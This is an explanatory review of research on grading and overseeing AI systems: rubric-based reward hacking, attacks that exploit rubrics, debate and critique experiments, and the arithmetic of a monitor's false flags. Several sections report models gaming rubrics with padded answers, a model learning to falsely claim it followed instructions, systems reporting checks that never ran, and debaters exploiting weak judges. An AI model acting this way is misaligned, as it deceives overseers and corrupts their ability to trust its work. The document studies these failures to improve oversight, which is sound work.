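In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished grader errors from gaps in the rubrics. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric generated by language models. Some training runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then checked the results.

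The researchers first looked at each criterion for which the model began to earn credit during training, and counted the credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. In medicine, the share of wrong credit rose from 39% to 65% during training under the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong grader. Both graders made similar mistakes, most often giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement. For example, a grader might accept an answer that recommends a scan when the criterion also asks for an explanation of the scan's risks.

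So a better grader prevented much of the misapplication. But after medical training with the strong grader, the same three AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, and the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

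The mix of criteria in the rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to avoiding faults such as false statements. The trained model satisfied 42.5% of the first kind by weight, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the second than before. A rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every false or irrelevant thing an answer might add.

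Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for facts to mention and one for making no false statements. A short answer mentions four of the facts and says nothing false, so it scores 5 out of 10. A long answer mentions seven facts and makes three false statements, so it scores 7. Training on these scores will favour the long answer, even though the grader applied every criterion correctly.

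Even the judges without the rubric had instructions that named five qualities, including conciseness, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Those instructions may explain some of their preference for the untrained model. No doctors compared the two models' answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once. They also note that their analysis of the criteria shows a correlation and doesn't establish the cause.

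Testing a model on a second rubric may not reveal what the first one omits. The medical model trained with the strong grader also improved on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote. This improvement is not fully independent confirmation that its answers got better, because about 76% of the weight in HealthBench also goes to things an answer should contain, so HealthBench is likely to miss some of the same faults.

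### Criteria that have to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal but disputes that omission is the whole explanation. In its main experiment, training the small model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, which physicians had agreed on and which played no part in the training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria included whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

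The paper traces much of the decline to adding up the points, which lets a model make up for a missing decision with easy points from elsewhere. The researchers tested this by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups that correspond to stages of a medical protocol. A group earns its points only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it. If a group of three criteria is worth w points and the model satisfies them independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the expected reward is

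w × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

For example, suppose the group is worth three points and contains one hard criterion (deciding correctly whether the patient needs urgent care) and two easy reminders. The model makes the right decision 20% of the time, always gives the first reminder and gives the second half the time. If each criterion earned one point separately, a 50-percentage-point improvement on either the decision or the second reminder would add half a point. If the model earns points only when it meets all three criteria, that improvement adds 0.3 points for the reminder (3 × 0.2 × 0.5) and 0.75 for the decision (3 × 0.5 × 0.5), so the model gains more from learning to make the difficult decision.

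Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer does something unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care.

| Reward in medical training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 54.1 |
| Separate points, added up | 26.0 |
| Separate points, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, word for word, in groups | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 36.7 |
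| ProRubric | 36.8 |

Regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, so the way graders combine criteria clearly matters. But asking the grader for one overall score worked about as well as the full method, which suggests that the benefit comes from not adding up separate points. More than 60% of the loss remained under every alternative. In science, regrouping the original wording recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5, so the rubric's content evidently matters too.

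Grouping criteria makes better use of the knowledge in a rubric but doesn't add any. If the engineers' rubric has no criterion for when the patients' blood pressure was measured, the flawed analysis can satisfy every criterion in every group. A failure clause could supply the missing requirement, but whoever writes the clause has to know to include it. In ProRubric, a model writes the clauses, and removing them lowered the medical score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs.

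### When models write the rubrics

Overseers who do not know what to ask for might have a model write the whole rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested whether this helps a grader choose the better of two answers, using difficult pairs in which the worse answer was more polished. The graders were two models of about eight billion parameters, Tulu3 and Qwen3, and each received rubrics written by its own base model.

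| Rubric given to the grader | Tulu3's accuracy | Qwen3's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

On average, the rubrics made little difference, but the bad ones lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points. A grader with a bad rubric may reject an answer it would have preferred without one. Overseers who write criteria for an unfamiliar field therefore risk making the grader less accurate than if they had left it to its own judgement.

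The figures for good rubrics need some caution because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on whether they distinguished the correct answer from the incorrect one, and a rubric that favours the correct answer will tend to raise accuracy. The experiment shows that graders follow their rubrics, but not that anyone could pick out the good rubrics without already knowing the answers.

More elaborate rubrics are not necessarily better. RAND, an American research organisation, found that grading with a single simple rubric often worked best. This fits the result that Haiku did as well with a plain prompt as with rubrics.

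A model may also write a bad rubric even when it has all the information it needs. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks whose question calls for a conclusion that the accompanying documents do not support. One question asks for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about patients already in hospital, so an honest answer has to say that they give no such probability. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that followed this reasoning scored 100 out of 100, and the honest answer scored 36.

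One criterion in this rubric is wrong, so applying it more carefully would not help. A general reader could catch the error, because the absence of trials doesn't show that a drug has no effect. The model that wrote the rubric probably had the knowledge to catch it too, but did not use it when writing a rubric for a question that demanded a number.

Qin and colleagues tested eleven models as rubric writers. For each task, another model read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. They counted the rubric as exploited if this answer scored at least as high as the honest answer while making claims that the documents did not support. A checking model identified those claims using a certificate, which describes what an honest answer may and may not say.

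The models' rubrics could be exploited in 8% to 26% of cases on 150 tasks. The rates were 36% to 98% on 45 hard tasks, which Qin and colleagues had selected because at least two of three earlier models had failed on them. With rubrics that followed the certificates, the attacker succeeded on none of the 45. Knowing exactly what would count as dishonest was therefore enough to write a rubric that resisted this attacker. But the certificates also defined success in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that such rubrics would resist every kind of dishonest answer.

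Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the rate on the hard tasks for all three models that received the instruction, from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. Only the last change was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the three comparisons. A general warning seems to help somewhat, but it is a poor substitute for saying what would be wrong in the particular case.

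The rates also depend heavily on which model checks the answers. Qin and colleagues had three models check the same set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores. The share counted as exploited was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two models also flagged all 15 cases that Claude Opus 5 flagged, so the results agree that exploitation occurs but differ on how common it is. Since the checkers shared the same certificates, their agreement could also reflect a shared mistake.

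### Attacking a rubric before using it

Developers can look for gaps by trying to exploit a rubric themselves. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this in a method called RubricArmor:

1. An attacking model writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion in the current rubric.
2. A grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious defect.
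3. A repairing model revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks.
4. A reviewing model checks that the revision detects the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

The cycle stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. In a simple example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks until the repairing model adds a criterion about the location.

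Yang and colleagues measured how often graders with these rubrics scored the better of two answers higher, averaged over nine sets of questions. Accuracy was 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote directly, 74.0% with the best competing method, and 77.1% with RubricArmor. On one benchmark, the number of criteria per rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria. Models trained on the improved rubrics also did best on 13 of 15 performance measures.

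Accuracy rose less, to 71.7%, when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer. Models may contain information about many errors that they don't list when asked for criteria, and an example can bring it out. An example also lets the judge confirm that the defect exists before anyone changes the rubric.

Of these repairs, RubricArmor does the most to reduce what overseers need to know. The engineers could run it on their rubric without knowing any statistics. If the attacking model wrote an analysis with the bad blood-pressure adjustment, and the judge detected the error, the repairing model would add a criterion that the engineers could not have written. But the models still have to supply the statistical knowledge. An attacker that has never learned about the error is unlikely to use it deliberately, and a judge that treats the adjustment as good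 practice would reject a successful attack as harmless. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can carry over into the rubric.

### Learning which rubrics to trust

Kawabata and Sugawara also tried to protect graders from bad rubrics. Their method, C2, starts with pairs of answers in which the better one is already labelled. In their experiments, the labels came from a dataset of AI feedback. A model writes 16 rubrics for each pair, which count as helpful if they push the grader towards agreeing with the label and misleading if they push it away. One model then learns to write helpful rubrics, while the grader learns to recognise and ignore misleading ones.

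Training graders to identify which rubrics are reliable made them much less sensitive to bad ones. When nine out of ten rubrics were bad, a Qwen3 grader with this training was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary one. With the rubrics it would normally use, its average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 74.7% to 78.5%. The weaker Tulu3 grader gained far more from a more knowledgeable rubric writer than from the training. The training raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3%, but it reached 70.4% without it when a larger model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the rubrics.

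C2 doesn't require people to write rubrics, but whoever supplies the labels still has to know which answers are better. Suppose the engineers supplied them and preferred analyses with the bad adjustment because they didn't know it was bad. A rubric that warned against the adjustment would push the grader away from their choice, so C2 would classify the rubric as misleading and train the grader to ignore it, even though it could have corrected the engineers' mistake.

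### Graders that use tools

A grader can also be wrong about things that a computer could easily check. ReVeR, a method from *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), therefore gives the grader a Python interpreter. The grader can write a short program to count words, find forbidden terms, check a file's format or do arithmetic, and then base its verdict on the output. It still judges qualities such as relevance and reasoning by reading.

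ReVeR writes a rubric from the task alone, before seeing any answers. It separates hard rules, which an answer must satisfy, from principles, which an answer can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree. Each satisfied hard rule adds one point, and the principles together add less than one:

score = hard rules satisfied + (average principle score) / 101

where each principle receives a score from 0 to 100. An answer that satisfies four hard rules and averages only 10 on the principles scores about 4.10. An answer that satisfies three hard rules and averages 100 scores about 3.99. Good style therefore can't make up for breaking a rule, although one hard rule can still compensate for another.

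With tools, graders need less human help to check the facts of a case. A monitor with a similar tool could search the log for the robustness check that the engineers' system claimed to have run, and confirm that the blood-pressure readings date from six months into the trial. But finding the date doesn't show why it matters. The rubric also needs a criterion about adjusting only for suitable variables, and a person or model has to know enough statistics to include it.

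ReVeR's training also depends on labels that say which of two answers is better. Liu and Wang had a larger model write rubrics and grade pairs of answers without seeing these labels. They kept only the 73% of cases in which the model's verdict agreed with the label and the output was in a valid form. This filter removes many of the model's mistakes when the labels are right, but it also removes the model's correct verdicts when the labels are wrong because of the labellers' blind spots.

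Liu and Wang also found that a grader's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of its rubrics. They trained their rubric writer further, rewarding it whenever its rubric led the grader to the answer people preferred. The grader then picked the preferred answer more often, but the rubrics agreed less with experts' rubrics. A rubric can lead a grader to the right verdict for the wrong reason, for instance by rewarding a feature that good answers happen to share. In another of their experiments, a model trained with the most accurate of the competing graders learned to claim that it had followed its instructions, but it followed them less well than before training. A monitor chosen only for its accuracy on known cases could have the same weakness.

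### Behaviour as a clue to other errors

Overseers who can't write a good rubric for a subject may still learn something from how a system behaves. In one experiment, researchers trained a critic, a model that assesses another system's work, on 24 features that mostly concern behaviour. This suggests that behaviour can partly predict failure. Engineers could describe many of these features without knowing the field, for example whether the system ignored an error message or claimed too early that it had finished.

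To see how this might help, suppose the engineers have 1,000 analyses. Sixty report a check that never ran, 40 contain the bad blood-pressure adjustment, and 12 have both errors, perhaps because both are more common when the system rushes. A biostatistician who read the 60 analyses that misreport the check would find 12 bad adjustments, compared with only two or three in 60 analyses chosen at random.

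The other 28 bad adjustments would still go unnoticed, because a system can make a statistical error without misbehaving. The clue would also disappear if the company trained the system to stop inventing checks.

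## Experiments with judges who know less than the system they judge

A rubric has to contain the right criterion before grading starts, whereas critiques and debates help overseers while they are judging a particular piece of work. A model points out possible faults, or two models argue, and the overseer decides what to believe. Most experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can tell whether the help led judges to the right answer.

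Judges can know less than the system because they lack information or because they lack skill. Some could easily answer the question if they had time to read a text, or permission to see it. Others, like the engineers with the clinical trial, have all the information and still can't work out the answer, so experiments on judges who lack skill are the most relevant to the engineers.

### Critiques of summaries and code

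Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries of stories and articles (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect. Labellers found this flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques.

People's critiques were about as accurate with help as without it. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid, and 71% of the aided ones. But people wrote more critiques with help, so the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. The percentages imply that the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39.

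These labellers mainly lacked time or patience. They had the original text, so when a critique claimed that the summary left out a character, they could check. The engineers would find it harder to confirm a critique of the blood-pressure adjustment.

Saunders and colleagues also found that models detect flaws that their critiques leave out. They compared two ways of using a model to choose the better of two summaries. In one, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each summary, and people judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the problem was. The estimates led to better choices than the critiques, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. A monitor with this weakness could give the engineers a warning they could not investigate.

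*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described them. This made the critiques easier to grade, because the graders knew what a good critique should mention. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught more inserted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about fifty minutes per program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they lacked relevant knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular software library. So the critics probably supplied some knowledge the contractors lacked.

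The critics also invented bugs more often than people did, and critics that caught more real bugs tended to invent more. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, partly because they deleted some of its comments. The contractors could run the code and look things up in manuals. The engineers can run the trial analysis too, but it will finish without an error message even if the adjustment is unsound.

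McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of the answers. CriticGPT probably led reviewers to real faults, though persuasive critiques could also have led them to mark down some good answers. Even with any such persuasion, about three quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantial downgrade.

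### Non-experts with an assistant

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes one of the earliest sandwiching experiments, in which people answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model, using no special method. Some questions came from specialised exams in subjects the participants didn't know well. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants were short of time because they had only five minutes per question.

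| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Help from a model closed 55% of the performance gap between unaided people and experts on the exams, and 63% on the stories. The help was therefore nearly as useful to people who lacked knowledge as to people who lacked time.

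The experiment was small, however. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each because that person did better alone than the model did. Participants could also learn when to trust the model because they saw the correct answer after each question, which the engineers would not. But participants improved by only 0.7 percentage points on average between the first and second halves of the work, which suggests that this feedback had little effect.

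Confidence rose along with accuracy. Combining the four participants' answers gave the maximum possible confidence, 99%, on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. The model was not trying to mislead anyone, and its help might have produced more confident mistakes if it had been.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In most of the early debate experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge asks questions. When people played the experts, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Dishonest human consultants deceived them 40% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which reviews this experiment, attributes many of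 the judges' errors to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

When AI systems took the expert roles, judges were about as accurate with debate (78%) as with consultancy (80%). The models of 2023 argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges did not need an opponent to point out the flaws. More persuasive models could make consultancy much less safe.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used stronger language models as debaters, again mainly with stories hidden from the judge. Debate helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. In a few tests where the judge could see everything, debate was no better than letting the judge answer alone, although the judge was then the same model as the debaters.

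*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, using weaker language models in place of human judges. When the judge couldn't see the article a question was about, it did better with debate than by guessing, but no better than when it was given the article. When the judge had all the material but was less capable, as in mathematics or graduate-level science, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

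Much of the early success therefore came from helping judges find evidence they could already understand. A debater can settle a dispute about a story by quoting it, but a quotation helps less when the judge lacks the knowledge to interpret it.

Debate did have one advantage over consultancy when the AI system chose which answer to defend. Judges rejected wrong answers much more often in debates, although they also rejected a few more right ones. In consultancies, judges believed the system about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so a system trained on their approval would learn to repeat its own mistakes.

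### Debates where the judge lacks skill

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates on unfamiliar science. The topics included mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

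Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after a consultancy, so debate corrected some false beliefs. The percentages correspond to 92 participants, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy at roughly 47% to 67%. Although the participants clearly improved, this interval includes the 50% expected from guessing, so it isn't clear that they ended up better than chance.

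The judges were right more often when they were confident. In a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups, 61.3% of answers were right after the debate, compared with 74% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Overseers could accept their own confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert, but about a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

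AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, its accuracy fell further during the debate, from 13% to 8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% with the same kind of instruction. Debate can evidently correct a mistaken judge or give it better arguments for its mistake.

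In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions that predict when debate will help. A strong model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Neither the solver nor the critic had to argue against its own assessment, and the judge could see the whole problem.

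Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. Judges in those pairings approved wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found two things that separated the groups:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.
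- The judge checked what the critic said and did not merely summarise it.

The judge gpt-oss-20B did little checking of its own when it had a critic. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had worked something out for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Its accuracy did not change, perhaps because the critic was no better than the judge.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. One independent critique may therefore be enough, in which case this kind of oversight would require few resources.

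With only five pairings, the two conditions are a reasonable hypothesis at best. The engineers would also find them hard to apply. A critic with statistical knowledge would probably judge trial analyses better than the engineers, but they would need a biostatistician's answers to confirm it. Checking the critic's argument also takes some of the knowledge they lack, unless the argument depends only on dates and counts.

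### Detecting a flaw and naming it

Elasky and colleagues also measured how well the same model solves and checks problems. The stronger models in their pairings solved 60% to 74% of the problems and judged proposed solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. This supports the view that checking is easier than solving, but less strongly than it seems to, because a model that approved every solution would be right whenever the solution was, or about 60% to 74% of the time. Only the improvement over that baseline comes from checking.

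A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. Experts had marked or described the errors in the flawed solutions. Models had to say whether each solution was sound and, if not, identify the error. In the law, surgery and Lojban tests, they did this sentence by sentence.

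| Subject | F1 for recognising sound work, best model | Errors correctly identified, best model | Errors correctly identified, human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | Not tested |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | Not tested |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| US law | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
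| Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

Models already matched or beat the human experts on several of these tests. The strongest models tested, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, so newer ones would probably do better. Some of the human scores are a weak standard for comparison. The 34% in medicine comes from a single clinician, measured against answers that several clinicians had agreed on. A Claude model was also used to judge whether each description matched the expert's, so some of the disagreement may be about wording.

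GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at explaining the flaws. If a monitor correctly flags the trial analysis but wrongly gives the sample size as the reason, the engineers might check the sample size, find nothing wrong, and dismiss the flag.

A reference answer helped models find errors. In science, the best model identified the first error in 69% of flawed solutions. When o3 also received the correct solution, it identified 78.5%. Recchia and colleagues also noticed that both models and people often missed flaws in arguments that reached the right conclusion. Readers apparently look harder when they see a wrong conclusion. The engineers have no correct analysis to compare with and no way to tell that the conclusion is wrong.

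### Errors in research papers

Research papers resemble the engineers' problem more closely, because they are long and an error could be anywhere. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested AI systems on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors in their equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool, which uses more computation on each paper, found 26 of the 29 (89.7%).

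People had made these errors by accident, which makes the test more realistic than one with planted errors. But the papers had been retracted, and the models' training data may have included discussions of what was wrong with them. Proofs also have clear standards of correctness, so high recall on proofs doesn't show that a model would find a questionable adjustment in a medical study.

Planting errors in papers allows tests in more fields. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten papers. It also cites a similar test by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, which had very similar results. The best configuration in that test recovered 71.6% of the errors planted in papers from eight subject areas. Nobody knows how well planted errors represent those that researchers make naturally. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used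 language models to plant the errors. This method can produce hundreds of cases with little effort, but it may favour errors that language models generate easily.

All of these figures measure recall. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* points out that planting errors can't measure precision, because a paper may already contain other errors. When a model reports something besides the planted error, an expert has to decide whether it is real. This takes a lot of work. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), the researchers themselves checked 316 reported mistakes in 60 published AI papers, which they could do because AI is their own field.

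Models can flag most of what they are shown. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". GPT-OSS 120B flagged more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals, and Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all articles. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal. Even if half the articles contained clear errors, a model that flagged 90% of all the articles would flag at least 80% of the sound ones. These were not the strongest models, and a better prompt might have helped, but they would have scored highly on a test of recall alone.

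### Wider gaps in ability

Oversight may become harder as the difference in ability grows. Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which treats oversight as a game between players of unequal skill. It uses Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If one player is rated d points below another, the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

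At a difference of 400 points, the weaker player wins about 9% of the time.

Overseers might avoid such a large gap by having a trusted model supervise a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. But each added step is another chance to fail. Suppose the rules of the game give the overseer an advantage worth 300 points. Bridging a 400-point gap in one step then succeeds 36% of the time. Two steps of 200 points are best in this example, since each succeeds 64% of the time and both succeed 41% of the time. Four steps of 100 points succeed 76% of the time each, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.

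Engels and colleagues studied four games: debate, the party game Mafia, hiding a backdoor in code, and a wargame. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for this staged kind of oversight at a fixed gap in ability between the overseer and the system, and the rates for all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger. These results favour debate over the other three games but give no reason to expect any of the four to keep working at every level of ability.

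A single rating also hides differences between subjects, such as reading logs and judging statistics.

Training could widen the gap in persuasion even when the system's answers don't improve. In most of these experiments, the debaters had not trained against the judges they faced, but Carro and colleagues describe two later experiments that did include this training. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker AI judge. Accuracy in mathematical reasoning improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In a 2026 experiment led by Zachary Kenton, training through debate produced less reward hacking than a standard method based on AI feedback. Having an opponent may therefore slow the rate at which systems learn to exploit a judge without preventing it.

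### Judges that share mistakes

Adding judges should help if their mistakes are independent. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven AI judges, some of which they had instructed to hold a false general belief. The judges read a debate and then discussed it with one another.

When all seven judges were copies of the same model, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. When the judges were different models with different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no clear difference in either case.

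Judges in the minority sometimes switched to the majority's answer. In the panels of seven identical models, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. So discussion tended to spread mistakes among copies of the same model and to correct them among different models. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

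People did better when they voted without discussion. The majority vote of their separate verdicts was 62.5% accurate after debates, up from 43.1% before. But the participants were strangers with varied beliefs, whereas the engineers learned the same rule of thumb about adjustment, so a vote among the engineers might only confirm that rule.

Adding AI assistants also helps the judge little if none of them looks for flaws. To test whether a critic helps only by adding computation, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two models that each argued for their own solution. On programming problems, the second advocate did not produce the improvement that a critic did.

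### When most flags are false

Errors may be much rarer in everyday work than in these experiments, where wrong answers were often about as common as right ones. Suppose that 1% of analyses are flawed, and that a monitor flags 90% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones. In 10,000 analyses it would raise

0.90 × 100 = 90 correct flags, and

0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false flags.

Only 90 of the 585 flags (about 15%) are correct. The engineers can't tell which ones, and they would be right about 85% of the time if they dismissed every flag.

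It helps to write the calculation as a ratio:

correct flags / false flags = (flawed / sound) × (recall / false-alarm rate)

With recall at 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the odds that a flag is correct are 1/99 × 18, or about 0.18. For half the flags to be correct, recall would have to be 99 times the false-alarm rate, so at the same recall the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

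The overseers could ask the monitor to report only the faults it is most confident about. If this lowered recall to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 1%, the monitor would raise 60 correct flags and 99 false ones, so 38% of its flags would be correct. McAleese and colleagues found this kind of trade-off with CriticGPT and did not know which balance would be best for training. For the engineers, the best balance depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

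The engineers could also hold a debate about each flag, in which the monitor defends it and another model attacks it. The experiments with human judges give a rough idea of what this might achieve, if we assume that the engineers judge correct and false flags equally well and keep a flag only if the monitor persuades them.

| How well the engineers judge debates | Correct flags kept | False flags kept | Share of kept flags that are correct |
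| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No debate | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Right 57.6% of the time, as on unfamiliar science | 52 | 210 | 20% |
| Right 84% of the time, as with human debaters and a hidden story | 76 | 79 | 49% |

At 84% accuracy, debate would remove most of the false flags and lose only 14 correct ones. At 57.6% accuracy, it would lose 38 correct flags and leave four false flags for every correct one. This is only a little better than discarding flags at random, since 262 flags chosen at random would include about 40 correct ones.

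The true figures could be higher or lower. The engineers might do better if they knew that most flags were false, since they could demand stronger evidence. But one capable model has already accepted the false flags that reach them, so these flags may be harder to judge than ordinary mistakes.

A second monitor could also help, but how much depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent, both monitors will flag 81 of the flawed analyses and about 25 of the sound ones, so 77% of their shared flags will be correct. If it instead repeats half of the first monitor's false alarms, both will flag about 248 sound analyses, and only 25% of their shared flags will be correct. Models like GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 3 27B, which found "clear errors" in nearly every article, would almost always agree, but their agreement would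 be little evidence that an article was flawed.

Debate could also reduce the work of an expert the engineers consult afterwards. A biostatistician who needs half an hour per analysis would take about 290 hours to read all 585 flagged analyses, but about 78 hours to read the 155 that remain after debates with 84% accuracy.

The engineers could get closer to 84% if they could settle more disputes by looking something up, as they could with the date of the blood-pressure reading. None of these experiments measured how many domain failures an opponent can reduce to facts that a non-expert can check.

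## Experiments on carrying monitoring from checkable to uncheckable domains

When a debate about a flag does not end in something the overseers can look up, they have to rely on the monitor's judgement. Researchers have tested whether a monitor trained on work that people can check, such as the engineers' code, can also judge work they cannot check, such as the statistics. They train a model on one kind of task, then measure its accuracy on another kind using correct labels that they withheld from training.

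### Reward models on unfamiliar tasks

Many of these experiments use reward models, which score answers much as a monitor does. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them across 69 changes of task, including changes of subject, difficulty and language.

In the first results, LLaMA-30B, an open model, seemed to have learned what following an instruction means. After training only on Python programming tasks, it chose correctly on 84% of questions about American history, where guessing would give 50%. After training on easy visual puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones.

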